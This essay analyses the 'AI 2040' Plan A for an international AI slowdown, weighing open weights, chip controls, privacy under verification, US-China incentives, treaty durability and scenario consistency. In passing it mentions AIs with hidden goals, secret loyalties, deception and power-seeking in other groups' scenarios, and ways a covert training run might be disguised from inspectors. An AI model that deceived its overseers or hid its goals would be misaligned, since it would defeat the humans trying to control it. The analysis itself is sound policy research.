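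Like Davidson, Plan A would favour algorithms that work only at large scale, so that covert projects could read about them but not use them. Huge libraries of training tasks are also hard to pass on. One defender of the plan estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. If so, the leaks in the table would matter much less, but nobody knows whether regulators could keep research focused on such algorithms.

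Current evidence supports controlling hardware. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the largest successful training run on scattered computers was only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

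Better algorithms would change this. If they made training 100 times more efficient, the same model would need only 0.05 to 0.1 percent of those devices. To keep the deal, governments might then have to monitor ordinary computers or redesign their chips. Plan A already suggests taxing or redesigning consumer hardware if production reaches about twice today's level. So publishing too many of the wrong algorithms could eventually lead to much more intrusive controls.

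### What would replace open weights?

Plan A stops companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search people's computers for old ones. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but thinks such models might disappear anyway. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and if a frontier model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies may want to give one away.

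Instead of open weights, the plan offers public algorithms, so that any company with enough compute can build a comparable model. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. This would protect people against a single company or government controlling all advanced AI. But it would give them less independence than open weights do, because they would still need some company's permission to use a model.

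The blogger 1a3orn, who wrote *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, thinks this independence is valuable even to people who never use it. Open weights let a medium-sized company run AI on its own servers, and let specialist firms sell private access to everyone else. He compares this with strong encryption. If enough ordinary people use encryption, governments can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later needs protection can switch to it.

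*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Buterin, who wants many people to have capable AI, welcoming the plan's openness about research. He also worries about AI companies and thinkers who say open source is bad and want their own side to dominate. He sees no way to avoid the trade-off between slowing AI down and leaving people free to develop it.

Kokotajlo says Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights. When someone objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the plan's proponents replied that they probably would eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. The case for the ban therefore depends on how quickly people can build those defences. The European think tank CFG similarly says that open-weight models help prevent concentration of power but require robust defences against misuse.

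### How long does a head start last?

Staged access is a possible compromise. A company first gives a new model to people who defend important systems, then lets ordinary customers use it on the company's servers, and releases the weights only later, if at all. This lets defenders prepare without permanently reserving the best AI for a small group. But it works only until someone else releases an equally capable open model.

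Estimates of that delay range from about three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match earlier scores by closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. The gap is longer in computer security, where the open model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

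The gap may also be closing. Mozilla, which promotes open AI, finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends are short to extend that far, but they are a reason not to count on the present delay lasting into the 2030s. The estimates leave out unreleased models, so defenders could have more time if they got access to models before public release.

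A few months can be enough time to fix software but is far too little to improve the ventilation of most buildings or build vaccine factories. Barak makes a similar distinction. He expects AI to eventually favour defenders in computer security, so he would put at least as much effort into helping them as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biology. Because open models keep improving, he sees restrictions on models' answers about biological weapons as a way to "buy time" for other defences.

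A fixed delay therefore suits computer security better than biology. For models that could help someone make a pandemic virus, governments would have to wait until particular defences were ready, however long that took. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends openness where people can manage the risks, and public investment in the ability to monitor and respond to misuse.

The United States could not enforce such a wait alone, because most open-weight models are Chinese. Alexander thinks a ban on American companies serving these models would do little, while a Chinese ban on producing them would work. According to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it by September 2026. Giving defenders a longer head start would therefore take some of the same cooperation between the two governments that a slowdown would.

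A company can keep a model's weights private and still give very wide access to the model. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to misuse an American model. He may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he has a reason not to if the company might detect him and expose his whole operation. Companies can do this kind of monitoring only when customers use models on company servers, and it requires a person or a program to read what customers write.

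### Who could read the conversations?

1a3orn argues that Plan A would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Most AI would run in registered data centres, where equipment on the network cables would give governments access to readable text. By then people would be using AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. He asks whether any system of such universal oversight has ever been justified.

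The plan promises some privacy through zero data retention, which means a company keeps no record of a conversation. But 1a3orn reports that the plan limits this to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic version of the guarantee, and 100 billion with no guarantee. If companies fully used all three allowances, only one chip in a million would carry the full guarantee, or one for every 80,000 people in a world of eight billion.

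These are shares of computing power, much of which would go to things like research and robots, so the share of conversations that are private could be far higher. The plan would allow full privacy for ordinary uses such as chatbots, medicine and law, though only with AIs less capable than the best ones. 1a3orn's more serious complaint is that the plan includes elaborate ways to punish a country that breaks the rules on chips, but none to punish a country that stops respecting privacy.

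Alexander defends the plan against the charge that it would create a surveillance state. He compares the rules on chips with those on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but hardly affect anyone else. He adds that companies already monitor conversations. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the shooter's ChatGPT messages to the police. These arguments are a good defence of registering chips, but they only partly address 1a3orn's worry about what governments could read afterwards. At present an American official who wants someone's messages has to get them from a company and give a legal reason, a step the official could skip with direct access to the cables.

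Engineers may be able to check the chips without giving anyone such access. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the data centre keeps the data and inspectors receive only signed codes, which commit the data centre to that data without revealing it. Inspectors can later demand a random sample, which goes into a secure system that reports only a result in an agreed form.

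Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run from random samples because the run is large. Suppose a company disguises one as ten million ordinary conversations, and inspectors check one conversation in a million at random. If each check would expose the fraud, the chance of missing it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 0.005 percent. The same sampling would almost never catch a terrorist who asked a few questions about a virus. So governments could enforce a limit on training while reading very few conversations, but to catch individual misuse they would have to examine nearly every conversation with a dangerous model.

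Barak would have AI do that examination. AI monitors would follow clear rules about what they may report, no human could see the data, and companies would delete it after a fixed time. This would protect people from curious employees and officials, but not from a government that changed the rules, because it could use the same monitors to find political opponents as well as terrorists.

Replying to 1a3orn for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argued that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He thought only Plan S could seriously claim to be less frightening. He also said Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private computing. This fits the sampling example and suggests that governments could relax the limits on privacy without endangering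 the deal, if they had other ways to handle misuse.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also quotes, accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a future in which AI develops freely and nothing goes seriously wrong. Their underlying disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, and Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control.

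### Would the people in charge keep sharing power?

Even if a private version of the plan is technically possible, governments may not choose it. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay argues that every plan for spreading power has a variant in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they would always do better to choose that variant. Plan A without private conversations is one example, and the commenter asks why China would agree to anything else. Alexander describes another, in which a government bans open weights but never makes companies publish their research.

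The AI Futures Project side answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them still democracies, would be far better than a single dictator. Transparency is supposed to help those democracies stay democratic by exposing any leader who uses AI to seize power.

Whether that works depends on what happens after the exposure. Leaders gain by switching to Plan X* if

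G > p × L

where G is what they gain from the switch, p is the chance that others discover it, and L is what they lose if that happens. Suppose G is 10 and L is 30. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 6, so they switch. If published records raise the chance to 90 percent, the expected loss is 27 and they don't. But if L is only 5, because courts are weak or voters don't care, they switch even when discovery is certain.

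Transparency should therefore work fairly well against AIs with secret loyalties. Training records make them easier to find, and customers, rival companies and foreign governments all have reasons to reject them. Transparency is much less useful against surveillance, because records of research don't show who is reading customers' conversations. The rivalry between America and China helps enforce limits on training, but it doesn't protect citizens from surveillance. China would gain little by punishing the American government for spying on Americans, and would hardly destroy its own data centres over it.

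The form of enforcement also matters. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buterin says that a power to cut off chosen people's AI while exempting oneself is much more tempting to abuse than a power to shut down everyone's. He considers Plan A's mutual destruction of data centres an improvement on earlier ideas because a government that destroys others' data centres also loses its own.

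Plan A eventually relies on AIs to refuse orders from anyone attempting a coup. Barak doubts that this kind of safeguard would work. An AI in a classified system might see too little of what was happening to recognise a coup, and armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to design AIs that leak government secrets, even in a good cause. He would rather give legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI to monitor the government. This could make abuses of power more likely to be discovered and the consequences for leaders more serious, but only while those institutions still have the power to act on what they find.

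Some kinds of sharing are also harder to take back. A government can cancel a privacy guarantee overnight or order companies to cut off their customers, but it can't recall published research or open weights. This makes open weights dangerous when a model could help someone start a pandemic, and also a more dependable check on power than any promise of access.

### Which combinations can last?

The table sets out what each combination needs in order to last, and how good the evidence is that it can.

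| Combination | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public research, controlled chips | Dangerous AI still requires many specialised chips | Good for now, weak for the 2030s |
| Early access for defenders, open weights later | Defenders finish before open models catch up | Fair for software, poor for biology |
| Limits on training, private conversations | Inspectors can rely on samples, and governments can't quietly demand more | Promising designs, no political test |
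| Open weights for the most capable models, weak biological defences | Nobody who wants a pandemic can start one | Poor |

These combinations can interfere with each other. One reader of *AI 2040* noted that newly published techniques might make old open-weight models dangerous. A government could approve a model's release on good evidence and find two years later that public research had made the model far more capable. Regulators would have to consider what people might do with each model later, as well as what it can do now.

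Secret research, restricted models and government monitoring would also be compatible, and together they would be more stable than most of the combinations in the table. Secrecy would hide abuses, restrictions would leave outsiders with weaker AI, and monitoring would help officials find anyone who objected. Each would strengthen the others, much as Barak fears. A government could end up with this arrangement without planning to, by responding to one emergency after another, while every arrangement that spreads power needs someone outside the government who can defend it.

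*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Buterin's suggestion for avoiding controls that are imposed too early. Both sides would agree now on events that would make them much more willing to accept a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extremely severe pandemic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. The approach would also work better for some dangers than others. A company can restrict a model on its own servers after a warning, but if the warning is a pandemic that someone caused with an open model, it will be too late to restrict that model.

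## Would rival states and companies keep to the plan?

Mowshowitz's doubt that anyone would honour an agreement applies to the slowdown too. A slowdown lasts only while each party prefers staying to leaving. *AI 2040* assumes that China and everyone else follow their own interests but that America chooses wisely, so it does not test whether America would prefer to stay. We therefore need to check whether China's interests would lead it to sign, and how much of the story depends on the assumption about America.

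### Who gains from a tie?

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that China would have two reasons to sign. Its leaders would share American worries about social disruption and loss of control. They would also be losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

The second reason is also a reason for America to refuse. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts Beijing by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

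Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models might give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it calls enormously advantageous. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. By Plan A's reasoning, a longer lead would make China more willing to sign an agreement and the United States less willing.

Whether any deal could suit both countries depends on how dangerous they think a race would be. Suppose a race ends in disaster for everyone with probability d, and a deal lowers this to e. A country that expects to get a share s of the world's future wealth and power by racing does better under a deal that gives it a share q if

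q(1 − e) > s(1 − d)

The table uses invented numbers. America expects 80 percent from a race, and the deal leaves a 10 percent risk of disaster.

| Chance of disaster in a race | Least America would accept | Least China would accept if it expects 20% | Least China would accept if it expects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 18% | 44% |
| 60% | 36% | 9% | 22% |

If the danger is only 20 percent, America would refuse an equal split. China might still accept a smaller share if it agreed that it was behind. If China expected half, the two countries' demands would add up to 115 percent, and no deal could satisfy both. If the danger is 60 percent, an equal split would suit both countries whatever China believed about its chances. These calculations leave out pride and the fear of a stronger neighbour, which would lead China to demand more. Even so, they suggest that fear of disaster could make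 a deal possible where a lead alone would not.

1a3orn doubts that China will fall behind or see itself as behind. American models may be about eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. He isn't sure whether the American lead will grow or shrink, whether it would bring dominance, or whether China's leaders would foresee that dominance. He finds it hard to imagine a rising, confident power deciding within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive deals in history.

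Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more. That works if China catches up and both governments know it, but not if America thinks it is far ahead while China thinks they are level, since neither would then want to give much away. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Plan A's open research would correct mistaken beliefs, but only after both sides had signed a deal.

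In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that there may be no deal both governments would accept. He adds that many agreements looked impossible before they were signed, and that Covid lockdowns would have seemed unthinkable in January 2020.

### If the deal collapses

American leaders would also have to consider where they would stand if the deal collapsed. In Davidson's analysis for Forethought, China's share of the world's compute rises from 8 percent before the deal to 20 percent in 2040, and published research lets its companies catch up in algorithms. If both sides destroyed their new data centres, America would regain its advantage in compute, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant, possibly under a single global dictator. He still expects Plan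 A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of this outcome. He would prefer a version that kept today's balance of power, but if Friedman is right, Beijing would probably be less willing to sign it.

China might also sign without meaning to comply. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if the covert project failed. Low odds are a weak deterrent, because a government might accept a one-in-ten chance of a decisive victory if the penalty for getting caught were light. Plan A's heaviest penalty, destroying the new data centres, also hurts the country that imposes it.

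Ordinary economic growth could also strain the deal. Alexander calculates that if America's economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and America could easily crush China. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to monitored zones, so both governments have one more valuable thing to hold back.

Kokotajlo gives a good example of planners who dismissed a rival's best move. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers war-gamed their attack. The player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners set the result aside because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know. A fair test of Plan A would let someone play China with instructions to win, if necessary by signing the agreement and then cheating.

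### Settling disputes

Even governments that wanted to comply would disagree about what the deal forbids. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after release. The technique could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and yelling on both sides, Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

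Cases like this are behind 1a3orn's complaint that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. He argues that countries can bargain and threaten without a treaty, and that an agreement is supposed to narrow what is open to bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. He asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He suspects that a procedure would be hard to find, because one that suited one country would tend not to suit the other, and neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote. He also doesn't see why decisions that follow bargaining power should be wise.

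Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He thinks open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise their way through each dispute. 1a3orn replied that the lack of structure would deter governments from signing, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that their greatest rival could cripple their economy.

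Kokotajlo's answer defends the deal once it is in force, but 1a3orn's point about signing it still stands. One remedy is a default rule that needs no deciding vote. If either government objects to a technique, the technique stays banned until both approve it. This would fit the plan's capability limit, which the two governments raise together. However, either government could then block harmless research to win concessions on something else. A written procedure is also a weak constraint on a great power that resents it. In 2019 the United States halted the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of new judges.

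### Is there really a race?

Richard Ngo expects leaders to fear AI's effects at home first, so he thinks it is misleading to picture two rivals deciding whether to race. American Republicans remember social media companies censoring them, and Democrats worry about the power of technology owners such as Elon Musk. China's Communist Party could use AI for surveillance, but ordinary people could use it to express discontent, and Chinese leaders care a lot about stability. Leaders who feared for their own position would be cautious. Ngo points out that domestic conflicts absorbed America even at the height of the Cold War, and that it competed hardest in space, where it could do so without reorganising the whole economy.

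If he is right, talk of a race can bring one about. Ngo compares such talk to the mathematician John von Neumann's reported case for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The two superpowers avoided nuclear war without one. Ngo would base any treaty on existing domestic regulation, because leaders could use a deal imposed from above to consolidate power at home.

Mowshowitz replies that most readers would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and that the project talks about a race because policymakers in Washington do. He too would now start at home and then invite China to match the American rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

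That order makes the story less dependent on China signing an agreement, but America would have to slow down before China had promised anything. In Ngo's account, a president might restrain AI to satisfy frightened voters, a motive that *AI 2040* leaves out. Fear at home could also have the opposite effect if leaders decided they needed the strongest AI to control their opponents.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

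Worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Ten days before the summit, both governments dismissed the idea of a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports Trump's view that the only guardrail America needs is a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

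Other reports suggest why Beijing is suspicious. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes a Chinese state outlet, cites experts who believe that both sides of the American debate want to hold China back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the writer mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination and his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

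The US and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, they agreed on further talks and a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

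In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi both wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

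Talks and a hotline restrict nobody, so they are weak evidence that either government would accept limits. They fit Ngo's view that rivalry leaves room for cooperation, but neither leader has shown the caution he expects. The Chinese reaction also counts against the simplest argument for Plan A, because China is behind and isn't asking for near-parity. But nobody has offered it near-parity. Chinese commentators object to a slowdown that they think would preserve America's lead, and Plan A would largely remove that lead. A serious American offer of near-parity would be a much better test of what China wants.

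### How long do such treaties last?

Alexander gives two examples of arms control, the START agreements and the Iran nuclear deal. The START agreements lasted far longer, about 30 years in total, but that total is less reassuring because it combines two treaties. The first was in force from 1994 to 2009 and New START from 2011 to 2026, so the United States and Russia had to negotiate again after about 15 years. Plan A's deal has to last about 11 years.

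The Iran deal's failure matters more for Plan A because America withdrew in 2018 under a new president, even though international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying. Good verification didn't save the agreement, and *AI 2040* assumes that America will be wise. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

Replying to a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors estimated about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040. Spread evenly over 11 years, that is a risk of about 6 percent a year. If alignment took until 2050 and the yearly risk stayed the same, the deal would have only about a 27 percent chance of lasting that long.

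These two cases are too few to give a reliable average, and neither agreement restricted China, although China was a party to the Iran deal. The Council on Foreign Relations describes China's record of keeping arms control commitments as poor. START limited weapons that were expensive to keep and that neither side wanted to use, whereas an AI deal would hold back something that becomes more profitable every year. Plan A is meant to offset this by giving members a growing share of the wealth, so that they would lose more by leaving as time passes, but this helps only if a government believes that leaving would mean losing its share.

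### Would companies hold back?

Companies face a similar problem, because one that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

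They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word that actually came next, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.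 Companies could then respect the limit while their models became more dangerous, so they would also need to test what the models can do.

Companies take a legal risk even by talking about limits. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the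 same limit on every company would avoid much of this risk, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

Governments could also reward companies for restraint. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, avoid exclusion from valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance. The same rewards could support limits on capability, but only if the rewards were worth more to a company than the sales it gave up.

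A government might also take over the AI companies. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argued that a president who believed in superintelligence would never leave it in private hands, and one who didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. But a president could believe in superintelligence and still leave it to companies, because governments already let private firms build weapons and run nuclear power stations under close supervision. Still, a takeover would be a simple promise to make to voters who dislike AI companies, and *AI 2040* needs to explain why no candidate makes it.

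A company's public support for limits is weak evidence that it would keep to them, because it can accept a limit set above every current model without changing what it is doing now. Support for a binding law that would delay its own next model would be stronger evidence. The best evidence would come from a company that reached an agreed limit before its rivals, stopped there, let outsiders confirm this, and kept its customers and investors while the others caught up.

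## Checking all the preconditions together

The critics and authors in the last four sections noticed clashes in specific plans. Comparing every precondition with every other may turn up clashes that nobody was looking for. Several groups have used this approach on the future of AI, mainly to prepare governments for a range of futures rather than to find out whether a good one could happen.

### What other scenario builders ruled out

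The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and fairly independent of each other. Each factor is a statement that is either true or false. One is that a method exists for aligning AI whose work people can no longer judge, and another is that at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have a binding agreement that restricts AI development. Nine factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG describes four rules for discarding combinations, which together would leave 210.

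Some of the rules are judgements about what could happen. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't make AI a security priority unless progress was very fast. It also ruled out a world with no agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else and America is less than a year ahead of China. These conditions contradict each other only if the leader is American, which the rule assumes. A Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone else would fit both descriptions.

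CFG dropped other combinations because they seemed less useful to policymakers. For example, it left out worlds where anyone can download a powerful model but nobody causes great harm with it. CFG expected governments to learn more from cases of misuse, though it didn't think this outcome unlikely. Such a world is close to the future Buterin hopes for, so anyone who took CFG's scenarios as a complete list of consistent combinations would wrongly conclude that his story is inconsistent.

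In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting five scenarios year by year, with more than one ending for each. In "A Bright Winter", an enormous training run disappoints investors, and AI becomes a cheap, useful and widely available tool. The outcome is good only because AI never becomes very capable. In "Licensed Utopia", which is closer to a transition story, a major AI incident slows development, and the automation of AI research then continues under control. In that scenario's other ending, "Unstable Pause", competition restarts the race after the same incident. CFG chose not to say how likely any of its scenarios is.

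The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios the office built in 2023. The original had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, or 32 combinations. Analysts cut these to 13 by testing each outcome against the others, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties and five scenarios. The office added one of these, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities. In it, AI can do most remote work by 2030, people stay involved in most tasks, and allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone follows them.

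In "Augmented Growth", AI remains well below superintelligence. In "Take-Off", the only scenario where AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, countries neglect safety in an arms race and the AIs have hidden goals. None of the five scenarios combines the strongest AI with good security. The office left out any action by the British government because departments use the scenarios to test their policies. It says better futures are possible with the right intervention.

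The researcher Kyle Kilian's survey covers more possibilities. Its glossary, *Definitions for Conditions*, lists 15 dimensions with three or four states each, which allow about 34 million combinations. In the form, *Instructions*, respondents rank how plausible each state is and how much it would matter. Ranking states one at a time doesn't rule out any combination, but the list of states excludes some. The states under "AI Safety Risk" are AI whose goals nobody can align, AI that deceives people and seeks power, and AI with hidden misalignment that is extremely hard to find. None of them describes a world in which researchers have solved the problem, even though another dimension includes a world where alignment is under control.

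### Nine preconditions, 36 pairs

The table below compares the preconditions of the three hopeful stories in pairs. The marks are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change some of them. A tick means that both preconditions can hold without any special arrangement. A letter means that both can hold under a condition given in the next table. A cross means that at least one cannot hold in the form its supporters want.

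| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** People can tell good AI-produced alignment work from bad | A | A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **2.** AIs that are still safe to use can do most of the work | | B | C | D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | E |
| **3.** The work is finished before more dangerous AIs are built | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | F | G |
| **4.** The danger is recognised while there is time to act | | | | H | ✓ | C | ✓ | E |
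| **5.** The leading states can verify limits and want to keep them | | | | | ✓ | D | F | I |
| **6.** Covert projects stay far behind | | | | | | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| **7.** Defenders get strong AI before attackers do | | | | | | | J | E |
| **8.** Capable AI is widely available | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| **9.** No one gains the power to overrule everyone else | | | | | | | | |

The next table also repeats the check under two more hopeful assumptions, that AI progress is gradual and that alignment is easy. "Gone" means the problem no longer arises, and "harder" means the condition becomes more difficult to meet.

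| | Condition | If progress is gradual | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People can keep up with the research AIs produce | Easier | Gone |
| B | Something holds back AI progress while AIs work on alignment | Gone | Gone |
| C | The alarm doesn't have to come from the trusted AIs or from a successful attack | Easier | Harder |
| D | The limits leave researchers and defenders with strong enough AIs | Easier | Same |
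| E | No small group keeps the best AI for itself | Easier | Harder |
| F | Training dangerous AI still takes many specialised chips | Same | Same |
| G | The extra time comes from an agreement and not from one party's lead | Gone | Gone |
| H | Something besides fear keeps the limits in place | Easier | Harder |
| I | Governments that enforce the limits also obey them, and outsiders can check | Same | Same |
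| J | Defenders finish preparing before everyone else gets the same AI | Easier | Same |
| ✗ | None | Gone | Same |

Of the 36 pairs of preconditions, 19 are compatible, 16 are compatible only under some condition, and one is in conflict. The conflict is between making capable AI widely available and keeping covert projects far behind. Buterin wants people to have AI that no company or government can switch off, which means people need their own copies. A covert project can download the same models and immediately match the best public one, although a shortage of chips would slow its progress from there. How serious the conflict is depends on how capable the open models are. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A could work without its ban on them.

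Plan A avoids the conflict by giving people access through company servers. But this makes it harder to combine enforced limits with a balance of power. Two rival governments that check each other can stop either from dominating. They could still dominate everyone else together, and control over the servers would give them an easy way to do it. Wide access, limits and a balance of power are therefore less compatible as a group of three than in pairs. Courts, legislatures and smaller countries would need enough power to make both governments obey their own rules.

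Trusted AIs and an early warning are compatible because the warning can come from other AIs, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Defence raises a similar difficulty, because defenders who use their head start well prevent the attacks that would have persuaded governments to act. Officials therefore have to take failed attacks and worrying test results seriously.

The source of the extra time also matters. If one company gains time for alignment research by using up its lead, it may finish the work before anyone builds a more dangerous AI, but it then has the strongest AI in the world. An agreement avoids this concentration of power because rivals can catch up while the research continues.

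Gradual progress helps with almost all the preconditions. A covert project with a copied model would need years to turn it into a decisive advantage, so keeping the project far behind would matter much less. The outright conflict disappears, although criminals could still misuse the model. Rivals would have time to catch up with any leader, and accidents could accumulate and warn people before a catastrophe. But gradual progress doesn't make governments obey their own limits, and better algorithms could still reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI needs.

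Easy alignment helps less than it might seem to. It removes the need to find time for huge amounts of alignment research and to check it. But AIs that reliably obey cause fewer accidents, so governments have less reason to make or keep a deal. Obedient AIs are also more useful to someone who wants to seize power. A writer who assumes that alignment is easy therefore has to explain more about who controls the AIs and why those people don't abuse that control.

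### Consistent but unlikely

A story can satisfy every condition in the table and still have little chance of happening. If n preconditions have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them hold lies between these bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Suppose there are four preconditions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding. If they always fail together, the chance that all four hold is 80 percent. If no two ever fail together, their 20 percent chances of failure add up to 80 percent, so the chance that all four hold is only 20 percent. If they are independent, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

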